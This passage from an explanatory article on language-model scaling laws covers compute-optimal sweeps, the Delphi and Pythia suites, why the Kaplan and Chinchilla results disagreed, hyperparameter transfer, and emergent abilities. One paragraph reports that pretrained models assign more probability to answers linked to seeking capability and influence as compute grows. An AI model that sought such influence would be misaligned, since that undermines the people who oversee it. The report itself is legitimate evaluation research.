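| 3.2B | 32B | 2.37 |
| 10B | 10B | 2.33 |
| 32B | 3.2B | 2.37 |
| 100B | 1B | 2.49 |

The small model has plenty of text but too few parameters to use it, and the large model has the opposite problem. The best split here is one token per parameter only because the example treats parameters and tokens the same way.

Next, the researcher plots loss against the logarithm of N and fits a parabola, whose lowest point gives the best model size and the lowest loss for the budget. Repeating the sweep at 6 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP gives lowest losses of 2.60 and 2.13. From the smallest budget to the largest, the excess loss above 1.69 is 0.91, 0.64 and 0.44. It falls by about 30% each time, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.155.

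The final step is to fit the best model size at each budget against compute, which gives a rule for dividing the compute in a larger run. Fitting the lowest loss at each budget the same way gives the scaling law L(C) = E + A · C^(−α), which describes the return to compute.

In the table, a model about three times too large or too small has a loss only 0.04 higher than the best size, so a little noise can move the apparent best size a long way while barely changing the lowest loss. Xu and colleagues studied how this affects the rule for dividing compute. They found that the parabola method gives inaccurate results when the sampled sizes spread too widely, when they are not centred on the best size, or when parameters and tokens have different exponents. On the published Llama 3 sweeps, the method gave a best token count for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP about 60% higher than a direct fit did.

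That mistake would waste about 6.5% of the compute, which raises the excess loss by only about 1% when the exponent is 0.15. A suite can therefore give a good estimate of the return to compute even when its estimate of the best split is poor.

A direct fit estimates all five constants of the loss formula at once from every run, without fitting parabolas. Held and colleagues used sweeps in 2025 partly because earlier work had described direct fits as less stable. The 2026 paper, which Held co-wrote, found that the instability could be fixed. For any given values of the two exponents, the other three constants enter the formula linearly and can be solved for exactly, so only the exponents need a search. When Xu and colleagues removed badly centred or nearly flat sweeps from the Llama 3 data, the direct fit and the parabolas gave almost the same answer.

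Sweeps have another advantage over a suite with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, such as Cerebras-GPT. If D is always 20 × N, the penalties for a finite model and for finite training shrink together, so they are hard to separate in a fit. Researchers can use Cerebras-GPT to estimate the return to compute at that ratio, but not to find out whether another split of compute between parameters and tokens would have done better.

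### Delphi's curve

Delphi has the longest compute-optimal curve of the public suites in the table of designs, with sweeps and held-out runs that together span about four and a half powers of ten in compute. Marin reports that the largest run's loss came within 0.2% of the forecast from the sweeps, which stop at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

If that loss is around 2, an error of 0.2% is about 0.004. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply that the loss of compute-optimal runs should fall by about 0.45 between 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP, though this is only a rough scale because the constants come from different text. The error is around 1% of that expected improvement. If the improvement had fallen short by even a tenth, the error would have been about ten times as large.

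Marin's descriptions of the models give the forecast's error but not the fitted floor or exponent. They link to the data behind each figure in Marin's analysis, so outsiders can refit the curve. The forecast matched closely at 10²³ FLOP, but it could have done so even with the wrong floor, because a change in the exponent can compensate for an error in the floor.

Delphi's held-out runs also show how its recipe divides extra compute between parameters and training tokens. The 9.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 16 tokens per parameter, and the 25-billion-parameter model in Marin's *About Delphi* trained on 25. The larger model used ten times the compute, with 2.6 times the parameters and 3.9 times the tokens. Both models are close to Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, although the data, optimiser and architecture have all changed since 2022.

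*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a follow-up study, measures loss on mathematical text after a further stage of training. It fits a curve with a floor to runs that start from the smaller Delphi models, then compares the curve with runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. It also includes a plain power law for comparison. According to the study, the power law predicts too low a loss at very large compute because it has no floor. These results are only indirect evidence about Delphi's pretraining curve, since they cover mathematics after extra training, but they suggest that the power law Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 is a poor choice for long extrapolations.

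*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) challenges researchers' long-held assumption that changing a network's architecture shifts the loss curve without changing its exponent. The paper fits a separate compute-optimal curve for each of several architectures, including one that adds layers partway through training. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard network needed 1.55 times the compute of the growing one to reach the same loss. At 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit, the ratio was 1.8, and a 7.4-billion-parameter model fell on the predicted curve.

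If both architectures have the same floor, an exponent only about 5% larger would explain an advantage that grows this slowly. Such a small difference becomes clear only when researchers compare the two curves at matched losses. Delphi's curve therefore measures the return to compute for Delphi's recipe, and a developer who changes the architecture along with the scale may get a different exponent.

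### The return to parameters

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so comparing them measures the return to parameters. The return to compute is different because it assumes that the developer divides each compute budget well between parameters and training text.

The figures below use Hoffmann and colleagues' constants to show roughly how far apart these two returns are. They compare a suite of Pythia's design with a compute-optimal suite at the same compute. The figures are calculated, and Pythia's measured losses on the Pile would differ.

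| Change in compute (FLOP) | Drop in loss, 300B tokens throughout | Drop in loss, best split at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²² (70M to 12B parameters in Pythia) | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 2.2 × 10²² to 2.2 × 10²³ (a 120B model on the same text) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Across Pythia's models, which all train on the same amount of text, loss falls faster with compute than it would if each model's compute were split optimally between model size and text. With the compute used for the smallest model, a larger one trained on less text would have reached a lower loss. The 12-billion-parameter model is close to the best split, so its loss is almost as low as its compute allows. A chart of Pythia's loss against compute would therefore overstate the return to compute, because part of the improvement comes from a better split.

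Beyond Pythia's range of model sizes, the error reverses. A 120-billion-parameter model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have too little text for its size, and its loss would fall about a third less than in a compute-optimal run with the same compute. Someone who extended Pythia this way could mistake the shortage of text for a limit to scaling.

Comparing Pythia's checkpoints at equal compute would make its large models look worse than they are. The 12-billion-parameter model had used about as much compute after 30 billion tokens as a 1.2-billion-parameter model uses on 300 billion, so a researcher could assemble a roughly equal-compute sweep from partly trained models. But Pythia lowers the learning rate during training, which makes its early checkpoints poor substitutes for finished runs. Gemstones avoids this problem, though its largest model has only 2 billion parameters.

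Small kinks in Pythia's curve are also hard to interpret because the network's shape changes between sizes. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape has a small effect on loss, with a wide 6-layer network coming within 3% of the loss of a narrower 48-layer one. But under their scaling law for parameters, cutting loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. A bump of that size between the 410-million and 1.0-billion-parameter models could therefore come from shape alone.

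Good text is scarcer than compute for many developers, so it is still useful to know the level that a fixed-text curve approaches. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues held the data fixed and let compute grow. At first, adding parameters and rereading the data made models overfit, which means they learned details of the training text that did not help with new text. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger regularisation, including weight decay, which penalises large weights, at 30 times the usual value. Loss then fell steadily as a power law in parameters, and they used the level it approached to estimate the best loss that the fixed dataset allows.

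### Different kinds of text

An average loss can fall smoothly while different kinds of text improve at different rates. Using the 255 models from their sweeps, Held and colleagues fitted a plain power law to the losses of the compute-optimal runs on each kind of text, then compared exponents. They measured the gap between two kinds of text as the ratio of their losses. This gap narrows with compute if the kind with the higher loss has the larger exponent, and widens if it has the smaller one.

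One test measured loss on the correct answers to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For models trained on a mixture of web text and machine-written rephrasings, loss fell from 2.45 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.56 at 10²⁰ on science and mathematics questions, and from 3.16 to a fitted 1.61 on humanities questions. These figures imply exponents of about 0.10 for science and 0.15 for the humanities, so loss fell roughly one and a half times as fast on the humanities questions.

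The gap between the humanities and science narrowed with scale on all three datasets, but the training text affected how large the gap was at the start and how quickly it closed. For models trained on permissively licensed text, the humanities gap began at 29%, and by 10²⁰ FLOP every subject was within 5% of science. For models trained on filtered web text, the humanities gap began at 21% and was still 12% at the top of the range.

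The fitted lines can't continue for long, however. On the mixed web text, extending them would make the humanities loss fall below the science loss at about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gap would then keep widening. The two losses do converge within the measured range, but plain power laws cannot represent losses that become equal and stay equal. Held and colleagues advise treating the fits as diagnostics for comparing rates of improvement, not as fundamental laws.

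The researchers also tested the models on written English from different countries. As compute grew, losses on some varieties moved closer to the loss on American English, while others moved further away. Loss tended to improve faster on English from countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the training data. This correlation is strong, but it is based on about ten countries, and a large online population probably means more of that country's text in the training data.

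They also used a set of questions, written at Anthropic, that test for risky behaviour in AI systems. Answers linked to capability and influence became more likely as compute grew, while answers linked to adversarial behaviour did not. These results concern the probabilities that pretrained models assign to written answers, which post-training could change.

When loss falls at different rates on different kinds of text, the exponent of the average shrinks slightly as compute grows, because the slower-improving text makes up a growing share of the remaining loss. Averaging the science and humanities figures above gives an exponent of 0.125 over the first tenfold step and 0.123 over the second. That change is far too small to see over two powers of ten, but a longer curve could bend noticeably even if loss on each kind of text kept following its own power law.

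### Has any loss curve broken?

No public suite has shown a break in its compute-optimal loss curve. Delphi's curve is smooth over about four and a half powers of ten in compute, and Cerebras-GPT's over about four. The 2025 sweeps by Held and colleagues cover two. The 2020 runs by Kaplan and colleagues covered eight, but most of that range comes from models far smaller than any in current use, and the team did not release them as a suite. Pythia's nominal parameter counts span a little over two powers of ten, and the suite shows only the return to parameters.

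A break in scaling would be a departure from the fitted curve, including its floor, and it becomes harder to detect as runs grow. Xu and colleagues examined six real sets of sweeps and found no strong evidence that the noise in the losses changes with the compute budget. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, however, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.39 from 10¹⁹ FLOP but by only 0.13 from 10²² FLOP. Noise of the same size is about three times as large relative to the second gain. The largest runs therefore need the most repeats, but Delphi's largest run was not repeated.

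## Does keeping the recipe the same isolate the effect of scale?

Keeping the recipe the same isolates the effect of scale only if the recipe suits every size equally well, and a fixed set of hyperparameters rarely does. Larger models and training runs work best with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises from near zero. Identical values will therefore suit some sizes better than others. If a team instead tunes each model separately, the models no longer share their settings, and a gap between two of them may partly reflect how much effort the team spent tuning each.

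Either choice can create a false gain or a false plateau. We can reuse the invented recipe with a loss floor of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.15, and add a made-up penalty of up to 0.10 for settings chosen at the wrong size.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with ideal settings | Loss with the smallest run's best settings | Loss with the largest run's best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
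| 10²² | 2.71 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| 10²³ | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.35 |

The true gain over the whole range is 0.65, but it looks like 0.55 with settings that suit the smallest run and 0.75 with settings that suit the largest. The third column ends at 2.45, the same loss as the imaginary recipe with a wall at 10²⁴ FLOP, but here the settings are the only cause. Tuning each size separately can produce the same plateau, because a team can run many trials of a small model and perhaps none of its largest.

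Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained models of 14 million and 92 million parameters on as few as 25,000 words of speech to children. They kept the training procedure fixed as the data grew, and described the result as "fixed-recipe scaling" rather than a compute-optimal curve. When they tried other settings on the smaller datasets, stronger regularisation and longer training worked better than the fixed recipe in most cases.

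### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The best-documented case is the disagreement between the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.88, then lowered the exponent to 0.73 after correcting for the large batches they had used. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, in a rule usually called Chinchilla after their model.

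The difference between these exponents has a very large effect over a long range. The figures below extend each rule to Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with the excess loss calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, exponent 0.88 | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.52 |
| Kaplan, corrected to 0.73 | 820 billion | 120 billion | 0.36 |
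| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 |

With these constants, following the corrected 2020 rule would raise a developer's loss by more than a tenfold increase in compute could reduce it. The developer could easily mistake the disappointing loss for a limit to scaling.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their results differed from Kaplan's. Kaplan's team had planned its schedule for very long runs, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall when the shorter runs ended. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this and several other explanations in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They started with a set-up close to Kaplan's and corrected it step by step, fitting the exponent for the best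 model size each time.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up in proportion to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its size depends on the vocabulary and the model's width, so it makes up most of a tiny network but little of a large one. Kaplan's count left it out, missing about 10% of the compute for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore appeared to need far less compute than they did, and the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

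Warm-up distorted the results in a different way, because Kaplan's lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At small budgets, that was at least as long as the best run should have been, so models needed extra tokens to get past it. At larger budgets, the best token count grew slowly, and most additional compute went into parameters. Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

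Most of the remaining gap came from the optimiser. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The team tuned batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters, then fitted power laws to the best values to set them for larger models. They also had to change β₂, which controls how long the optimiser averages over the size of past gradients, because the usual value worked badly with small batches. With everything tuned, the rule predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same training compute.

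Learning-rate decay, the cause Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final fit left it out. But decay does lower the loss, and by more as compute grows. A suite trained at a constant learning rate, as the main Gemstones runs were, can therefore give a sound rule for dividing compute between model size and training data and still understate how much more compute lowers the loss.

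Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets but barely mattered at the largest. Kaplan's fixed values had therefore raised the loss of the small models, which exaggerates the return to scale. But leaving out last-layer compute had understated how much compute those models used, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The team's first and last curves of loss against compute almost coincide, even though the recommended model sizes are very different.

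Only the fully tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that extrapolated well. To test the extrapolation, Porian and colleagues trained their 901-million-parameter model once with about three times the compute of their largest sweep, and the loss matched the predicted trend. They take a predictable trend as a sign of good tuning. It is a useful sign but weak proof, because a penalty from poor tuning that grows steadily with model size would also produce a smooth curve.

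Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the discrepancy mainly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the tables that convert between tokens and numbers, and worked at small scale, where those tables are a large share of the model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under the same conditions, they got exponents close to 0.73. Their explanation overlaps with the last-layer one, but it doesn't account for the uncorrected 0.88, which Porian and colleagues explain by including the warm-up as well. Pearce and Song's own models were also tiny, with at most 5 million parameters.

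In both explanations, the problem lies at the small end of the range, where a recipe is most likely to fit badly. Porian and colleagues concede that scale alone may fix every problem they found, since in larger models the last layer becomes negligible and a fixed warm-up takes up less of training. They also tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio, which could have biased the result towards it. They think this unlikely, because their original settings had if anything favoured higher ratios at small scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* adds that one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three analyses disagreed with the other two until a later replication corrected its fitting procedure and used unrounded constants.

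### Matching the rules instead of the values

Suites such as Delphi use the same rules to set hyperparameters at every size, which helps isolate the effect of scale only if the rules are right. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes two ways to find them. A team can write the network's equations so that the best values stay the same at every size, or it can tune many small models and fit a formula to the best values.

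The best-known rule of the first kind is μP, short for maximal update parametrisation. In an ordinary network, extra width changes how far each training step moves each layer, so some layers may move too far while others hardly learn. μP adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to the width, so that every layer learns at a useful pace. A developer can then tune a small model and reuse its best base learning rate for a wide one. Later work extended μP to depth, and Complete(d)P, which Delphi's recipe follows, extends it to batch size and training length too.

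*Chimera* (2026) shows what happens without such a rule in image-generation models. The best learning rate varied about sixfold as the networks widened, and fell as they deepened. Scaling laws fitted to the badly tuned runs had a model-size exponent 0.08 to 0.10 higher than those fitted to the properly tuned runs, where it was about 0.5. When the laws are extrapolated over another three powers of ten in compute, this error makes the recommended model about twice as large as it should be. Images are a different domain, but Porian's team found an error in the same direction for text.

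Training length grows as well as width. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* found that longer training needs a smaller learning rate, and gives evidence that Meta set Llama 1's learning rate too high. Delphi corrects for training length with an exponent of 0.3, which halves the learning rate for every tenfold increase in text. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a steeper decline, with the best learning rate proportional to N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35), where N is model size and D is the amount of training text.

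Other fits appear to contradict these. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports that for an optimiser called Scion, the best learning rate grows with batch size B as B^0.62 and falls with training tokens D as D^(−0.56). In a small replication on lucaslingle's blog, the best learning rate rises slightly with the number of tokens. The difference may arise mostly because the blog's fit also lets batch size vary. If the best batch size grew in proportion to training tokens, the Scion rule would become D^(0.62 − 0.56) = D^0.06, a slight rise. A learning-rate rule therefore makes sense only with the batch-size rule it came with, and borrowing one without the other can leave some models in a suite better tuned than others.

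Weight decay also needs a scaling rule. Each training step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate η times the weight decay λ, so the weights keep traces of earlier updates for about 1/(ηλ) steps. *Power Lines* expresses this number of steps as a share of the whole run, τ = B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens, and finds that the best τ follows a power law in D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Cerebras-GPT holds D/N near 20, so one value of τ should work for all sizes. In Pythia, D/N falls from thousands in the smallest model to 25 in the largest, so the best τ changes with model size. Delphi avoids the issue by using an optimiser that needs no weight decay.

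Researchers still disagree about whether derived rules hold up in large runs. Zhou and colleagues tuned mixture-of-experts models of up to 3 billion parameters, then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with their fitted learning rate and once with settings transferred by an extended μP. The fitted rule gave clearly better scores on English and Chinese exam questions at both sizes. If μP generally undertrains large models, suites that rely on it will show a false plateau. But the comparison covers only one architecture and one way of applying μP to it. Delphi's close forecast, which used a transfer rule plus a fitted correction for length, is evidence that derived rules do hold up.

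*Small-Scale Experiments* finds, as Porian's team does, that larger models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters, so a configuration tuned on small models needs little adjustment at larger scale. In suites trained on fresh text, the more likely error is therefore an apparent gain from scale that comes from poorly tuned small models.

The opposite happens when models train on the same text more than once. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) swept weight decay and learning rate at 110 combinations of model and data, across nearly three orders of magnitude of compute. The best settings became more sensitive as models grew and as the supply of unique text shrank, so the usual practice of holding hyperparameters constant did worse at larger scales. Rules fitted to the sweep stayed close to the best settings in runs with 16 times the compute.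 A fixed recipe is therefore most likely to cause a plateau when a suite has run out of new text.

Chen and colleagues had to rule out a similar drift in their comparison of architectures. They project that the growing network's advantage over a standard one will keep widening and reach 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap would widen in the same way if the standard network's hyperparameters drifted from their best values as it grew. The team therefore fitted a separate recipe, including hyperparameter scaling, for each architecture. Their models no longer share settings, but the comparison is fairer because each architecture is near its best at each size.

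*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) describes a way to check a finished suite with little compute. If hyperparameters follow a particular scaling recipe, the training-loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple normalisation. A size whose curve departs from the others is suspect. Agreement is less informative, because models that trained alike may all have trained poorly.

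### What Gemstones shows about the fitted law

Gemstones includes many model shapes and checkpoints, so McLeish and colleagues could fit the same scaling law many times and see what changed the result. They used two methods, the first of which finds the best models along the lower edge of the loss curves and fits a line through their sizes. The second fits the full formula, with separate loss terms for model size (N) and training data (D), to every run. Both estimate an exponent for how the best model size grows with compute.

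| Data used in the fit | Exponent from the best models | Exponent from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints of the main runs | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Checkpoints after 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Runs at half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Runs with the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The largest disagreement in the first row comes entirely from the fitting method, since the models are identical. It is as wide as the gap between Chinchilla's exponent and Kaplan's corrected one. Over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, exponents of 0.46 and 0.70 lead to model sizes that differ about fivefold.

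Halving the learning rate raised the first method's exponent by only about 0.01, from 0.50 in the main runs to 0.51, when both are measured over the same 100 billion tokens. The main runs' overall result of 0.46 isn't a fair comparison because the half-rate runs stopped at that point. With the full formula, the shift is about 0.02. These small shifts are reassuring about the learning-rate rule that the team built in to cover different widths and depths. Lowering the rate at the end had a larger effect on the first method, raising its exponent by about 0.10 over a similar token range, but left the second method's exponent unchanged.

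The exponent is probably 0.80 after 120 billion tokens because model size varies fortyfold within that group of checkpoints, while token count varies only about threefold. Nearly all the extra compute comes from larger models, which pushes the exponent towards 1. The largest Gemstones model has 2 billion parameters, so every checkpoint in the group has at least 60 tokens per parameter, well beyond the usual optimum. The fit therefore describes only the sample, since the best split of compute between parameters and tokens lies outside it.

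Fitting fewer models also changes the result. McLeish and colleagues picked five Gemstones models similar in size and shape to five of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, matched their token counts and refitted both sets with the full formula. Hoffmann's exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61, and Gemstones' fell from 0.70 to 0.63. Much of the disagreement between the two studies disappeared when the fits used similar models and token counts.

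At equal FLOP, deeper networks reached lower loss and made fewer errors on benchmarks than wider ones. They also took much longer to train with common open-source software because of the time spent moving data between chips, which a FLOP count leaves out. If the models in a suite shift from deep to wide as they grow, the suite will therefore understate the return to compute measured in FLOP, but it may overstate the return measured in GPU-hours.

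These problems undermine advice on model size more than estimates of the return to scale, because a moderately wrong split of compute between model size and data barely raises the loss. However, poor tuning at one end of the range, as in Porian's experiments, directly raises the lowest loss at each budget.

### Chance differences between runs

Even well-matched models differ by chance. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* used the repeated PolyPythias training runs to track how closely each model's word probabilities followed simple statistics such as word frequency. These runs differed noticeably in the first ten steps of training and almost not at all afterwards. In another suite, a single odd checkpoint late in one 345-million-parameter run widened the uncertainty for that size.

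These results suggest that small models trained with different seeds end up much alike. They don't show how much the loss varies in its second or third decimal place, which matters more for the largest models in a suite. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across repeated runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.014, or 11% of the gain from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP by Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.03 instead, an unlucky pair of large runs could understate the gain by a third or more.

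Delphi's repeated runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP are useful because they measure run-to-run noise at much larger sizes than PolyPythias covers. Marin's model descriptions do not include the spread between the repeated runs, but the models are public, so anyone can measure it by evaluating them.

Repeated runs should ideally vary the data as well as the seed. In their main series, Feng and Frank trained on three random draws of text at each size, with several seeds for each draw. When they compared models trained on different children's surroundings, the models' grammar scores varied much less from child to child than across draws and seeds. A team with one run per child could have reported differences that came mostly from chance.

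### When a large run becomes unstable

Some problems appear only once a run is large and long, when starting again is no longer practical. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, had loss spikes even though the recipe had worked well at 8 billion. The spikes don't seem to reflect a smooth increase in difficulty with size, which would be a genuine effect of scale. A trial run at 70 billion parameters had also been stable without QK-Norm, the change to the attention layers that eventually stopped the spikes. Marin also notes that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, and suspects that better-tuned hyperparameters might have been enough.

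The finished model's loss can't settle the question because it doesn't reflect either recipe alone. The model trained on its first 2.7 trillion tokens with one architecture and its last 3.8 trillion with another. Without the switch, the run would probably have failed, and the high loss at 32 billion parameters would have looked like a limit to scaling.

Delphi includes QK-Norm at every size. The small models may not need it, but using it throughout means the architecture doesn't have to change at the larger sizes. Suite designers can do the same with any safeguard they expect the largest run to need.

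### A checklist for judging a suite

1. Look for the rules that set each hyperparameter, including how they depend on batch size and training length. Identical values across a hundredfold range of sizes are a reason for doubt.
2. Find out where the team tuned. A few runs at higher and lower learning rates near the top of the range are worth more than hundreds at the bottom.
3. Check that parameters and compute include the last layer, or refit the curve without the smallest models.
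4. Compare the width-to-depth ratio, the learning-rate decay and any final stage on special text across sizes.
5. At each compute budget, see whether the best model has worse ones on both sides of it. If the best is the largest or smallest tried, the optimum may lie outside the suite.
6. Set the spread between repeated runs against the gain from the last tenfold step in compute.
7. Read the training log of the largest run for changes that staff made along the way, such as a lower learning rate or a new optimiser.

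## Do test scores rise as smoothly as loss falls?

Most people judge language models by test scores, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, but these scores follow scale much less neatly than loss does. Delphi's loss falls smoothly across the suite, while its scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, do not rise smoothly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP gets between 0.5% and 2% of the problems right, and the largest, at 10²³ FLOP, gets 25.9%.

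A hard score records whether each answer is right or wrong, while a soft score measures how much probability the model gave to the right answer. Much of the dispute about sudden jumps in ability concerns this difference.

### How steady progress can leave a score at zero

Suppose a question has one acceptable answer, ten tokens long, and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. The table shows this chance as p rises in equal steps, with a thirty-token answer for comparison.

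| Chance of each token | Loss per token | Chance of a ten-token answer | Chance of a thirty-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% | below 0.01% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% | 4.2% |

The loss falls steadily down the table, but the ten-token score barely moves over the first three rows and more than triples between the last two. The score for the longer answer starts rising even later. Two tests of the same skill can therefore seem to improve suddenly at different scales only because one requires longer answers.

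The size of the test also matters. With 100 such questions, a model at 50% per token would score zero about nine times in ten, and a model at 60% would score zero slightly more often than not. The second model is six times as likely to get each answer right, but the test would often fail to separate them. A researcher could measure the difference by asking each question many times, since even the weaker model would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

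Real tests are less strict than this example. A GSM8K solution can take many forms, and the marker checks only the final number. But one wrong intermediate result usually makes the final number wrong, so a model still has to get several steps right to score.

Multiple-choice questions have a different problem. The answer may be a single letter, so the model doesn't have to get a long chain of tokens right, and guessing among four options scores 25%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace the problem to the comparison between options. A small model might give the right option a probability of 2% and a wrong one 3%, and spread the rest over words that aren't options. A larger model might give them 6% and 7%. The probability of the right option has tripled, but both models get the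 question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on five model families, including Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and OLMo, with twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute, on a scale from −1 to 1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the available options summed to one. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

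Part of that last drop comes from marking each answer simply right or wrong. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the correlation between compute and the mark is just 0.58, even though the pattern is as clean as it can be. The rescaling step is better evidence because the score is still continuous there. It shows that forecasting multiple-choice scores requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

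### The dispute over emergence

Sudden jumps in test scores are usually called emergent abilities, the name Jason Wei and colleagues gave them in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). An emergent ability is one that small models seem to lack and larger ones have, and that no one could have predicted from the trend in the small models. If such abilities are common, a suite of small models is little help in predicting what a large model will be able to do.

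Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, as in the ten-token example, and that a continuous metric on the same task often shows steady improvement. Too few test samples can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Shengding Hu and colleagues (2024) dealt with the sampling problem by repeating each question until the model succeeded, which can measure success rates far too small for an ordinary test to detect.

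Neither reply covers every case. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Du and colleagues claims that researchers can predict test performance only once pretraining loss has fallen below a threshold. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, treat these thresholds as real structural breaks rather than artefacts of the metric. Schaeffer's later work also weakens the 2023 argument. That argument suggests that the Brier score, a continuous measure that penalises a model for the probability it puts on wrong options, should restore a smooth trend. It did not do so on the multiple-choice benchmarks, because the link with compute had already weakened at the rescaling step.

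A threshold in accuracy doesn't prove a structural break. In the table above, the ten-token score starts to rise noticeably once the loss per token drops below about 0.4, although the model has not changed suddenly. To show a structural break, a researcher would need a soft score for the same task that also stays flat and then bends.

Even if the metric explains why smooth progress shows up as a jump in scores, the jump matters in practice. Someone who needs a complete ten-token answer gets almost nothing from a model that succeeds 0.6% of the time and a good deal from one that succeeds 35% of the time. A soft score gives advance notice of that jump.

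### Averages are easier to predict than single tests

Averaging over many tests can give a smoother trend. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Samir Gadre's team that performance on individual tasks can be hard to predict, while the average over dozens of benchmarks follows a clearer trend. Krajewski and colleagues report that, in the same work, the logarithm of the average error was nearly linear in loss.

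Average scores rise more smoothly than scores on single tasks because tasks start to improve at different scales. If twenty tasks each jump from 0% to 80% at a different amount of compute, the average rises by only four points at each jump. Forecast errors on different tasks also partly cancel. However, a developer cannot use a forecast of the average to predict which task will improve next, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about one particular dangerous ability.

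Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI used the average logarithm of the pass rate, a smoother measure than the share of problems solved. It also found that larger models could do worse on individual problems, even though the overall trend was smooth.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that single benchmarks are also predictable once models have left the floor. They trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted this law to each benchmark:

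−log Q = A / C^α

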